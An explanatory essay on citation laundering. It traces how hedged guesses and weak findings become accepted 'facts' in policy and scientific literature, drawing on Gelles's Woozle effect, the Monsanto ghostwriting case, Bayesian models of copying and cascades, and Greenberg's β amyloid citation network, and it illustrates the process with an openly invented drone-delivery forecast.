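# How speculative technology claims gain authority through citation chains in policy documents

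## What policy documents cite, and how authority differs from evidence

Officials who regulate a new technology, or decide how much to spend on it, usually have to act before anyone knows how it will turn out. So they rely on forecasts of how many jobs a machine will replace, how large a market will become, or how soon a danger will arrive. Some forecasts come from models or surveys. Others start as one person's guess in a speech or interview and reach an official document through a citation chain, a series of documents in which each supports a claim by citing an earlier one. Any evidence for the claim should be in the root source, the earliest document or statement in the chain.

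Readers at the end of a citation chain seldom see the original source. They see the name of a ministry, an institute or a congressional committee, and trust the claim partly because of that name. This is often sensible, because institutions with a reputation to lose do check things, and nobody has time to check everything again. But authority (who published the claim) is different from evidence (what anyone observed, measured or worked out). When a respected body repeats a weak claim, the claim gains authority but no evidence. This is called citation laundering, whether or not anyone intends it, and a laundered claim may still be true.

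### The documents and who checks them

Overton, a company that indexes policy literature, concedes that there is no broadly accepted definition of a policy document. Its own broad definition covers texts written mainly for or by policymakers and issued by publishers that concentrate on policy. Think tanks qualify because they openly aim to influence governments. *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026) puts the index at more than 21 million documents from over 2,600 sources. The three, who work at Overton, researched about 2,300 of those sources by hand to classify them. They had trouble separating some categories, and one open question was whether consulting firms are think tanks. The phrase "a think tank found" may therefore refer to work by a firm that sells research to clients.

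Government documents are the least likely to contain scholarly references, according to Overton. Think-tank papers have very roughly twice as many on average, and papers from intergovernmental organisations have many times more. These averages cover very mixed collections of documents, and a long reference list doesn't prove that any of the references support the claims they are attached to. Still, an official who takes a number from another government document will often be several steps away from any research behind it.

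An agency report comes from a government department or regulator and is written by its staff or contractors. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) set minimum rules for checking such reports in the United States. Specialists who had no part in the draft must review important scientific information before an agency releases it. For the most influential assessments, the agency must also publish the reviewers' names, their comments and its reply. The rules apply only to findings that represent an agency's official view. They do not directly cover studies supplied by consultants, companies, universities or non-profit groups, unless the agency adopts and spreads the findings itself. The Office of Management and Budget also admitted that agencies with their own review policies had not always followed them. It says reviewers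 typically examine the research design, the data collection and whether the conclusions follow, but it does not mention opening each cited source. A forecast used in a report's introduction to show why the subject matters can therefore easily pass review unchecked.

Think-tank papers look much like agency reports or journal articles, with footnotes and an executive summary, but each institute decides who reviews its papers. Some send drafts to outside specialists and some rely on their own editors, and readers can seldom tell which from the cover.

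The standard for hearing records is even looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Publications of Congressional Committees* (2014) describes a printed hearing as containing the edited transcript, members' questions and witnesses' answers, prepared statements, and supporting documents submitted to the committee. Editing a transcript does not require checking the claims in it. If a company founder gives a committee a forecast, it goes into the record whatever its basis, and anyone can later cite it under the committee's name.

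Committee prints cause the most confusion, partly because the name is so close to "committee report". Reports accompany a bill or present the results of an investigation, and chamber rules require committees to let dissenting members add their views. A print is a document, often staff research, that a committee publishes for its own use, and it is not a finding of Congress. GovInfo, the government's publications site, describes prints as "internal background information publications" in *Congressional Committee Prints*. Each committee has its own procedure for them, and they are not included in the Serial Set, the official series of congressional documents, because it holds what comes from the House or Senate as a whole. A print may not even represent the committee. According to ProQuest's *Committee Prints and Miscellaneous Congressional Publications*, the majority or minority staff can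 issue one alone, normally with a note on the cover. A footnote that reads "U.S. Senate, 2019" doesn't show whether the source is a report or a print, or who issued it.

Encyclopedia entries usually come last. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and other volunteers mainly check whether a statement has a reliable published source. This rule is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but an agency report or committee print can satisfy it even when its claim is weak.

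### Four changes at a link

Claims usually change as they pass along a citation chain. Wording that marks doubt or limits, such as "may", "up to" or "in one scenario", often disappears first. The invented chain below has four links, with one change at each.

| Document | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Talk by the founder of a drone company, January 2021 (root source) | "Drones could carry up to 30 percent of parcels in Denver within ten years." | |
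| Think-tank paper, June 2021 | "Drones will carry 30 percent of parcels in Denver within ten years, according to the founder of a drone company." | The hedge is gone |
| Agency report, December 2021 | "Drones will carry 30 percent of parcels in American cities within ten years, according to the founder of a drone company." | The scope is wider |
| Witness at a hearing, 2025 | "The founder of a drone company tells us drones will carry 30 percent of parcels in American cities within ten years." | The deadline has moved from 2031 to 2035 |
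| Committee print, 2026 | "Experts project that drones will carry 30 percent of parcels in American cities by 2035." | The founder has become "experts" |

None of these changes requires anyone to lie. The think-tank author tightened a sentence. The agency wanted a national figure but had only a local one. The witness repeated the agency's words accurately, but "within ten years" counts from when it is said, so the predicted date moved later. Units can change too, as when "parcels" becomes "freight", most of which is far too heavy for a drone. Whoever wrote the committee print may have thought "experts" a fair description of someone who builds drones for a living, but the word hides the fact that the claim came from one person who sold drones.

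The number 30 stays the same at every step, so the documents appear to agree. Someone who collects support for the claim in 2026 will find four publications from four publishers, but they are not independent, because an error in one can come from another or from a shared origin. If the founder made the figure up, none of the four supports the claim. The committee print also makes a different claim from the founder's, so either could be right while the other is wrong.

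Something similar happened in American debates over domestic violence. Gelles (2007), in *The Politics of Research*, traced a popular claim that such violence is the leading cause of injury to women aged 15 to 44, ahead of car accidents, muggings and rapes combined. It originated with two researchers, Evan Stark and Ann Flitcraft, who made a rather small survey of one emergency room and wrote that domestic violence *may* be a more common cause of emergency room visits than the other three combined. They gave the claim to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, which included it in material for the Surgeon General. People then credited it to the CDC or the Surgeon General instead of the two researchers. They also dropped the "may", applied the claim to the whole country, and replaced emergency room visits with injuries. A CDC scientist told every journalist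 who called that the agency did not recognise the figure as its own or as reputable, but Gelles later heard an expert witness present it in court.

Gelles took part in the disputes in this field, and his article argues strongly against the feminist account of domestic violence, so his broader conclusions call for some caution. But anyone can check his account of how this number spread against the wording of the original papers. He also did not treat a missing source as proof that a claim was false. His list included the claim that the United States has nearly three times as many animal shelters as shelters for battered women, which he thought was probably accurate even though he knew of nobody who had counted them.

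### Why forecasts are more exposed

Other researchers can at least check a report of fact. In 1984 the Minneapolis Police Experiment seemed to show that arresting violent men protects their partners. Further violence occurred in 10 percent of households where police made an arrest, against 24 percent where they only separated the couple. Other teams repeated the experiment, and their results gave anyone who had cited the first one a reason to stop. Gelles recounts that they found arrest worked no better overall than separation or counselling, and that unemployed men were *more* likely to be violent after an arrest than unemployed men who were not arrested.

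Nobody citing a forecast for 2035 in 2026 can check it against the outcome, and there is no experiment to repeat. A second forecaster who gives the same number may have taken it from the first. A reader can examine the reasoning behind the forecast, including the model and its assumptions, the forecaster's past record, and the trend so far. That reasoning is in the root source, if it exists anywhere. If the root source is a remark on a conference stage, there may be no reasoning to examine.

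Hedges also matter more in a forecast. "Up to 30 percent" is compatible with a result of 2 percent. With "could" and "up to," the founder's sentence rules out almost nothing, so even the outcome in 2031, by which time the budget will have been spent, would hardly refute it. Without those words, it becomes a prediction on which a city might plan its airspace.

This is a difference of degree. The emergency-room statistic could be checked from the start, yet it circulated widely for years, while a forecast for next quarter can soon be checked against the result. The domestic violence literature has a case between a statistic and a forecast. Gelles and two co-authors had estimated from a survey that husbands abused two million American women a year. They had also speculated that the number could be as high as four million if every respondent had told the truth and the survey had covered ex-husbands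 and boyfriends, and the four million figure came to be treated as fact.

### Names for the pattern

The oldest of the current names comes from *Winnie-the-Pooh*. In A. A. Milne's 1926 book, Pooh and Piglet follow the tracks of an imaginary animal, the Woozle, around a clump of trees. The tracks multiply because Pooh and Piglet are following their own footprints. At a criminology meeting in 1979, Beverly Houghton spoke of a "Woozle effect" in research on abused women. Gelles published the term the next year, and some later writers credit him with inventing it. In his description, one investigator reports a finding with its qualifications, a second cites it without them, and others then cite both, until the finding is treated as generally true. He used his own work as an example, since later authors had presented his study of a small sample as if the sample were large.

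The word "citogenesis" comes from the cartoonist Randall Munroe's xkcd strip *Citogenesis* (2011). It is a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells, as the fan commentary in explain xkcd's *978* points out. In the strip, a user adds an invented fact to Wikipedia, that a future US energy secretary designed the "scroll lock" key as a student. A hurried writer copies it into an article. When readers question the Wikipedia entry, an editor finds the article and cites it, and more careful writers then have what looks like a real source. This is circular reporting, in which a document cites a source that took the claim from that same document. The Woozle effect can arise without a loop, through a chain of citations that runs only forward.

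Adam Klein, a communication scholar, published a theory of "information laundering" in 2012 to explain how racist movements gain a hearing online. In his analogy, hate speech takes the place of dirty money. Klein writes in *Hate Speech in the Information Age* that search engines, political blogs and social networks "unwittingly" turn hate speech into accepted knowledge. In his account, only the people behind the original sites act deliberately, by designing them to look educational or scientific.

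### Design and carelessness

Proof of intent is rare and tends to come from outside the citations. The best-documented recent case concerns the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review under the names of three outside scientists, who concluded that Roundup poses no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made public internal emails from Monsanto, the manufacturer. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee proposed to produce a new paper cheaply by "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names", and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. Another employee hoped the review would become "'the' reference" on Roundup's safety.

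Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who study how science gets used, found that a paper Monsanto had a part in was among the most cited 0.1 percent of academic work on glyphosate. They wrote in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that government bodies, including the CDC and New Zealand's health agency, cited it without caveats even after 2017. Wikipedia editors defended keeping it in the encyclopedia because a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it. The journal retracted it in November 2025. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the acknowledgements properly disclosed Monsanto's part and that this part "did not rise to the level of authorship" (Undark, 2026).

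Without the emails, the citation trail would look ordinary. Officials cited a peer-reviewed article in a journal of the right field, as they are supposed to do, and an honest but weak review would have left the same trail. So can a simple mistake. Retraction Watch wrote in its own article that the World Health Organization's cancer agency calls glyphosate "possibly carcinogenic", when the agency's actual category is the stronger "probably carcinogenic", and nothing suggests a motive. Researchers who map citations, as Steven Greenberg did for one medical claim in 2009, can record who cited whom and in what words, but these records seldom reveal motives. Most studies of citation chains therefore cannot distinguish deliberate laundering from carelessness, and the term "laundering" should not be taken to imply intent.

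The emails also don't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. Undark reports that more than 60 toxicology and environmental health researchers, organised by the pharmacologist and consultant Christopher Borgert, have objected to the retraction. Bayer points to regulators around the world who found the product safe in what it calls independent assessments. Their independence is open to question because, according to the retraction notice quoted by Marion Nestle (2025), the review had a "significant impact on regulatory decision-making" for decades. A regulator's finding is separate evidence only to the extent that it rests on other studies, and the answer on cancer has to come from those studies.

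## Theory: when repetition adds evidence and when it does not

By 2026 the invented drone forecast had appeared in four publications from four publishers. Whether these give a reader more reason to believe it than the founder's talk alone depends on what people did with the forecast before repeating it. Probability theory can quantify this.

### Reports and copies under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every nine that it is false, which is a probability of 10 percent. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader then only has to multiply:

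new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the drone forecast is right. Someone then studies the matter and reports that it is right, and such a report is three times as probable if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. The reader's odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 percent.

If five people study the matter separately and all report the same thing, the reader multiplies the odds by 3 five times, or by 243 in total. Odds of 1 to 9 then become 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96 percent. This calculation is valid only if the five reports are independent.

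Now suppose one person studies the matter and four others copy the report regardless of what it says. They would repeat a false report as readily as a true one, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's estimate stays at 25 percent no matter how many copies there are.

Most copying is probably somewhere in between. An agency analyst may read the think-tank paper, find the drone figure silly and leave it out. Suppose each of four copiers independently repeats a true claim every time and a false one 80 percent of the time. Each repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Four repetitions multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 2.44, which raises the reader's probability from about 25 percent to about 45 percent.

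| What the reader has | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 243 | 96% |
| One report and four blind copies | 3 | 25% |
| One report and four copiers who each catch 20% of false claims, separately | 7.3 | 45% |
| One report and four copiers who all run the same 20% check | 3.75 | 29% |

So even sloppy checking is worth something. It takes about five of these copiers to equal one new independent report.

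The last row of the table shows how much it matters that the analysts check separately. If all four check only that the institute behind the paper is respectable, a false claim that gets past one of them gets past them all, so together they count as one check, worth 1.25. *Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) similarly argues that groups of experts who bring a greater range of critical viewpoints to a hypothesis are less likely to accept it in error.

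The calculation also assumes that nobody drops a true claim. In general, the value of a repetition as evidence is the share of true claims the copier would repeat divided by the share of false ones. Someone who drops a fifth of true claims and a fifth of false ones has a ratio of 1, so their repetitions add no evidence. Someone who drops 30 percent of true forecasts because they are dull, but only 10 percent of false ones because they are exciting, has a ratio of 0.78, so each repetition should make the reader less confident. The 20 percent figure is also an assumption, and it may be generous for forecasts.

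### Followers who judge and followers who don't

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and objected to simply counting how many people hold each view. He gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, so a method that gives weight to every reliable person would count each of them. But a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more about the matter from his followers.

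His proof uses the same likelihood ratios as above. The ratio for the guru and one follower both believing a claim is the ratio for the guru alone multiplied by a second factor. This factor is the probability that the follower agrees with the guru when the claim is true, divided by the probability that the follower agrees when it is false. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the combined ratio equals the guru's alone.

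Goldman extended the argument to followers who only sometimes agree with the guru. A follower who accepts 80 percent of the guru's opinions, or 40 percent, still adds no evidence if the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, a follower must be more likely to agree when a claim is true than when it is false. The follower might have separate evidence, such as another experiment, or might think of objections to the guru's reasons that the guru never considered and find that those objections fail.

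The copiers who catch a fifth of false claims meet this condition, so the 45 percent result is consistent with Goldman's argument. He denies evidential value only to claims copied without checking.

In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady replied that the principle behind the argument is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the reasoning in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Followers usually choose whom to follow. Sensible people may believe a weather forecaster without question because they know the forecaster's track record. They would be bad at forecasting the weather themselves but could be good judges of forecasters, in which case their trust is a reason to believe the forecast. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise.

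The copiers in the table check the claim, but this reply concerns people who check only the source, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose the reader thinks the drone founder is equally likely to be well informed or just a talker. A well-informed founder would make the forecast 90 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent if it were false. A talker would make it 30 percent of the time either way. The averages are 60 percent if the forecast is true and 20 percent if it is false, so the founder's word has a likelihood ratio of 3, as before. Now suppose a think-tank author who knows nothing about drones but a good deal about founders always repeats well-informed founders and repeats talkers half the time. The chance that the founder makes the forecast *and* the author repeats it is 52.5 percent if it is true and 12.5 percent if it is false. The ratio is now 4.2, and the repetition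 raises the reader's probability that the forecast is true from 25 percent to 32 percent.

Coady is right that a follower can add weight without examining the claim. But this follower also meets Goldman's condition. As far as the reader can tell, the follower is more likely to repeat the forecast when it is true (87.5 percent) than when it is false (62.5 percent), because true forecasts come from well-informed founders more often than false ones do. Much of the disagreement between Coady and Goldman is about which followers count as non-discriminating.

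This kind of support also has a ceiling. A thousand authors who vouch for the founder can at most convince the reader that he is well informed, which gives his word a ratio of 9 and brings the reader to 50 percent. Separate checks of the claim itself have no such ceiling, and ten of the copiers from the table would already bring the reader to 76 percent. Vouching also works only while readers know who is being vouched for. Once a committee print attributes the forecast to "experts", later readers cannot ask whether anyone who repeated it was a good judge of drone founders.

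Jennifer Lackey defended a position close to Coady's in 2013: a dependent opinion adds support if its holder exercised some judgement about the source, but not if the holder merely parroted it. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, answered with an imagined case. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies it. When Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should put the chances at about even. The millions are all rational and competent, but because they used the same method, their judgements count as one. Barnett's rule is that agreement adds nothing if a listener could have predicted it with certainty.

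For forecasts, shared methods matter more than deference to a single source. Ten institutes may all be competent and may never have read one another, but if they all extend the same trend line, they will predictably agree. Goldman similarly warned that experts who never influenced each other may still have learned from the same third person. Barnett's rule that predictable agreement adds no evidence needs a supplement, however, because unpredictable agreement can also add none. Goldman's example is a follower who agrees with a guru 40 percent of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right.

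In *What to Believe Now* (2012), Coady extended his defence to rumours. He argued that people tend not to pass on a rumour they find implausible, so many people have already checked a widespread rumour for plausibility, and belief in it usually becomes more warranted as it spreads. In the table's terms, everyone who passes it on is a checking copier. Alexandra (2014), in a critical notice also titled *What to Believe Now*, found Coady's argument about experts persuasive but not this one. Alexandra objected that what hearers find plausible depends on what they already believe, so a group that shares false beliefs will pass on false rumours that fit them. Rumours at work are an exception, since they tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. Alexandra's explanation is that these rumours matter to the people who hear them, several of those people have relevant information, and everyone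 knows which colleagues are unreliable.

A forecast for 2035 has few of these advantages, since no colleague down the corridor knows the answer.

Coady's book also contains a small citation chain. Citing a blog post, Coady reports that Tom Ridge, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, admitted that the Bush administration had manipulated terror alerts for political advantage. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *What to Believe Now*, compared the post with Ridge's memoir. The post mentioned only a push to raise the alert level on the eve of the 2004 election, which Ridge supposedly saw as politically motivated. In the memoir, two cabinet colleagues strongly urged him to raise the level, he wondered whether their reason was security or politics, and the level stayed the same. The claim therefore grew stronger from the memoir to the post, and again from the post to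 the book. The reviewer added that the alerts may still have been manipulated, but that the evidence would have to come from somewhere else.

### Cascades

Even people who reason perfectly can end up copying others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the standard model of this. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and set aside their own evidence because that is the best decision given what they can see. In the paper's example, a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a manuscript should lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections should lean further.

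In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private signal, a hint that is right 60 percent of the time. Each also sees what the earlier people chose, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin. Suppose adopting is the right choice.

1. The first person has nothing but a signal and follows it. The choice is right 60 percent of the time.
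2. The second person can work out the first signal from the first choice. If the second signal agrees with it, the second person makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the coin decides.
3. The third person may see two people who both adopted. This is evidence for adopting, and it outweighs a single signal against. The third person therefore adopts whatever the signal, and a cascade has begun. Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way.
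4. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so the third choice carries no information. The fourth is in exactly the third person's position and does the same, and so does everyone after that.
5. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third person starts again as if first.

The chance of a wrong cascade can be calculated from the first two people's choices. Both choose rightly with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48, where ½ is the chance from the coin toss. Both choose wrongly with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28. They disagree with probability 0.24, in which case the next pair faces the same chances. Some pair eventually agrees, so the probability of ending in a wrong cascade is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 percent.

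The same numbers confirm the third step. Two adoptions have a likelihood ratio of 0.48/0.28, or about 1.71, and a signal against adopting has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Their product is about 1.14, which is above 1, so adopting is still the better choice.

A cascade also starts quickly. With these signals, the chance that none has formed after ten people is less than one in a thousand. Once one has formed, the crowd becomes no better informed as it grows, because people's choices no longer reveal their private signals. The thousandth person chooses correctly 63 percent of the time, against 60 percent for someone who decides alone. If 101 people had written down their signals and taken the majority, they would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

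Bikhchandani and colleagues compare what happens when people can see earlier signals with what happens when they can see only earlier choices. If everyone can see the signals, a long enough run of contrary ones eventually reverses their behaviour. If they can see only choices, a cascade never corrects itself, but a modest piece of new public information can reverse it because everyone in it knows that it began with very little evidence. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of thirty years of such research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note that learning from others can also pool information efficiently.

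Citing differs from the model in several ways, some of them encouraging. An author can publish reasons and data along with a conclusion, so later authors can see the signal as well as the choice. An author can also hedge, or cite a forecast to dispute it, while people in the model can only adopt or reject.

Other differences from the model make citing worse. People in the model see every rejection, whereas an analyst who finds a forecast unconvincing usually leaves it out, and nobody learns of it. Everyone in the model has a signal of their own, but somebody who needs a number for a report's introduction may have no view on drones. People in the model also know the order of events, so they give no weight to choices made inside the cascade, while readers of policy documents may not know who copied whom. Experiments can test whether readers discount copies once they do know.

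The fragility may not carry over to policy documents either. Someone in the model who learns of new evidence changes course, but the wording of an old report stays the same when the facts change, and people keep citing the report.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

In the cascade model, nobody does any new research after the start. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled a scientific community that keeps testing claims and showed that it can still canonize false ones, meaning that researchers take them for granted and stop testing them. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* (2019) explains that this step matters because an invalid finding does little damage if everyone ignores it but can misdirect years of work if a field accepts it.

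In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly. Each test is either positive, supporting the claim, or negative, and the tests have known error rates. All positive results are published, but only some negative ones are. After each published result, readers update their belief by Bayes' rule, using the correct error rates but not accounting for the unpublished negatives. When belief gets close enough to certainty in either direction, the community accepts the claim as fact or rejects it.

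One of the paper's examples shows how this can fail. Suppose 5 percent of tests of a false claim come out positive by mistake, and 40 percent of tests of a true claim come out negative by mistake. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.05, or 12, and a negative one has a ratio of 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. If researchers run a thousand tests of a false claim, they get 50 positive and 950 negative results. If all of them are published, there are 19 negatives for every positive, and belief in the claim collapses. If only a tenth of the negatives are published, readers see 50 positives and 95 negatives, or about two negatives for every positive. Each group of one positive and two negatives multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 2.1. As more papers appear, readers therefore become convinced of a false claim, even though the researchers are honest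 and their methods are decent.

The result therefore depends mainly on how often negative results are published relative to positive ones. With these error rates and a strict standard of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to become accepted as fact unless a negative result was at least 20 percent as likely as a positive one to be published. They compare this with antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, where 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative. Another five negative studies were published with their results recast as positive.

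Requiring more evidence does not reliably prevent false claims from being accepted. If each new paper tends to push belief the wrong way, requiring more papers makes the wrong conclusion more likely. When a quarter of tests of a false claim came out positive and fewer than about 30 percent of negative results were published, requiring more evidence raised the rate at which false claims were accepted as fact. Selective analysis adds to the problem by raising the false positive rate above the one researchers report. If they report 5 percent but the real rate is 25 percent, a false claim can be accepted as fact even when every negative result is published.

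True claims nearly always became facts in the model, so an accepted fact may well be true. Journals may also be more willing to publish a negative result when everybody believes the claim, because the result is then more interesting. In many cases, far fewer false claims became facts when the model included this effect.

Policy documents have missing negatives too, because some people read a forecast and leave it out. Suppose ten agencies read the drone forecast. Space is short, so each has a 50 percent chance of repeating it if it is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. Four agencies repeat it. A reader who sees only those four multiplies the odds by 1.25 four times and goes from 25 percent to the familiar 45 percent. But each of the six omissions has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. All ten decisions together have a ratio of about 0.82, which lowers the probability from 25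 percent to 21. The same four documents can therefore be weak evidence for or against the forecast, depending on how many other agencies considered it.

The comparison with science makes the citation chain look better than it is in one respect, because a positive result in the model comes from a real test, even if luck produced it, whereas people can repeat a forecast without testing it.

### Forecasts that turn into plans

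The models treat a claim as something to believe or reject. Sociologists of technology have focused more on how people use forecasts and who is sure of them.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers and officials came to agree on how accurate their nuclear missiles were. The people who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how the figures were made. People who were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures, but had no part in the measurements, were more certain. Doubt was greatest among outsiders and supporters of a rival technology, such as Senator Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from the measurements. A good deal of policy writing comes from people in this position. A programme manager or sympathetic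 think-tank author is close enough to the work to use a number but too far away to have seen its defects, and can delete a hedge in good faith.

The trough is more a sketch than a measurement, and its horizontal axis combines distance from the work with loyalty to it. It also fits some forecasts badly. If a forecast originally came from a founder selling drones, the person closest to it may be the most certain about it.

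Harro van Lente's *Forceful Futures* (2000) describes how promises about technology become requirements. People usually treat a statement about future performance as a call to act rather than a description to check later. Once people expect drones to carry 30 percent of parcels, a city that has set aside no landing sites seems behind, a delivery company without a drone programme has to explain itself to investors, and an agency can ask for money to prepare. The founder's guess has become a target, and engineers who fall short of it are considered late. Carla Alvial-Palavicino observes that many emerging technologies exist mainly as speculative statements, but that these statements are still forceful enough to create alliances and attract investment.

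An agency that cites the forecast to justify a budget might well have cited it whether or not it was sound. If so, the citation shows that the forecast was useful to the agency, but it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost no evidence that the forecast is sound, however respected the agency is.

Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Chip makers came to plan around this prediction, and from the 1990s they drew up joint roadmaps listing the equipment and materials they would need, and by when, to keep pace with it. Suppliers who believed a roadmap had their machines ready on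 time, which helped make its forecast come true.

It is uncertain how much of this progress the forecast caused, because nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry without it. For many years, smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, so competing companies had reason to shrink them anyway. Belief and money are also not enough to make a forecast come true. Japan's government and computer companies spent a decade from 1982 on the Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce machines that reason, but it fell well short of its aims.

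Forecasts can be self-defeating too, as when a warning leads people to prevent the danger. Forecasts about AI may also affect their own outcomes through training data, since the text a language model learns from can shape how it behaves.

Repeating a self-fulfilling forecast can make it more likely to come true, but the repetition is not evidence that the forecast's author knew anything. If American cities build landing sites because of a committee print, and drones do carry 30 percent of parcels by 2035, the founder's figure will have been right. But it was still a guess in 2021, and anyone who planned around it before the landing sites existed was relying on that guess.

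## Citation networks: one medical claim and millions of policy documents

Models of cascades and of missing negative results explain how honest researchers could come to agree on a false claim, but not whether this has happened in any particular field. Finding out requires reading every paper on a single claim and noting what each one cites to support it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) does this for a claim about a muscle disease. Other researchers have since used software to count citations in millions of policy documents, which covers far more material but reveals much less about any one claim.

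### How Greenberg mapped the claim

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, examined a claim about β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that muscle fibres also produce this protein in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

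Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 766 articles that might mention β amyloid, or the molecules the body makes it from, in connection with muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed the molecules in inclusion body myositis. He copied out every statement about the claim, with its citations. He sorted the papers into those with primary data (experiments that tested whether the molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle), reviews, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and everything else. A colleague checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

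Greenberg's network contained 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. It records what each paper was cited for and leaves out citations on other subjects, whereas an ordinary citation database records only that one paper cites another.

He then ran an algorithm, similar to those search engines use to rank web pages, to find the papers with the most authority in the network. All of the top ten supported the claim, but only four had primary data. Five described animal or cell experiments, which cannot show whether patients' muscle contains the protein, and one was a review.

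### Six papers that almost nobody cited

The four authoritative papers with primary data all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Greenberg also found serious technical weaknesses. The researchers had not counted how many muscle fibres were affected, and their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its larger precursor protein.

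Six other papers had primary data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers. Researchers there found β amyloid's precursor in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease they examined, so it was not specific to inclusion body myositis. One of the two papers also suggested that the β amyloid itself could come from immune cells that invade inflamed muscle.

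Other papers cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94 percent of the citations went to the four supportive ones. Each supportive paper received about 50 citations, and each critical paper about two. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Distrust of particular laboratories cannot explain it, because the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones. Members of that laboratory cited primary data on β amyloid 104 times but never cited their own paper on the immune cells.

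These results were published and indexed, unlike the negative results in the model by Nissen and colleagues, but a reader who followed the citations would seldom have found them. Greenberg thinks many authors didn't know about the critical papers because no review mentioned them. He also points out that researchers have little reason to keep writing about something they did not find.

The same bias helped to justify new experiments. In 17 papers, researchers used animals or cell cultures that overproduced the precursor as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers. One team defended its genetically altered mice by citing evidence that patients' muscle makes unusual amounts of the precursor's messenger RNA. The researchers who supplied that evidence had later found the same thing in the other muscle diseases, but the team did not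 cite that finding. Later authors could then cite the mice as support for the claim that had justified making them.

### How reviews multiplied the support

Greenberg counted citation paths as well as citations. A path runs from a paper to one it cites, then to one that paper cites, and so on. Paths multiply much faster than citations do. If a review cites four papers and ten new papers cite the review, the new papers add ten citations but create 40 paths through the review to the original four.

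Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. There were only 28 critical paths. A single review was on 63 percent of all paths, and four reviews by one research group were on 95 percent, compared with about 8 percent expected for four papers picked at random. None of these reviews contained new data on the claim.

Greenberg calls this growth amplification, meaning that support for a claim expands because authors cite papers that have no data on it. Citing a review is normal and often helps readers, but it becomes amplification when an author cites the review as evidence for an experimental result that somebody else obtained. Greenberg notes that authors could avoid this by citing the original experiments. The count of 220,553 citation paths exaggerates how much anyone read, and is better understood as a measure of how much of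 the apparent support depended on a few documents.

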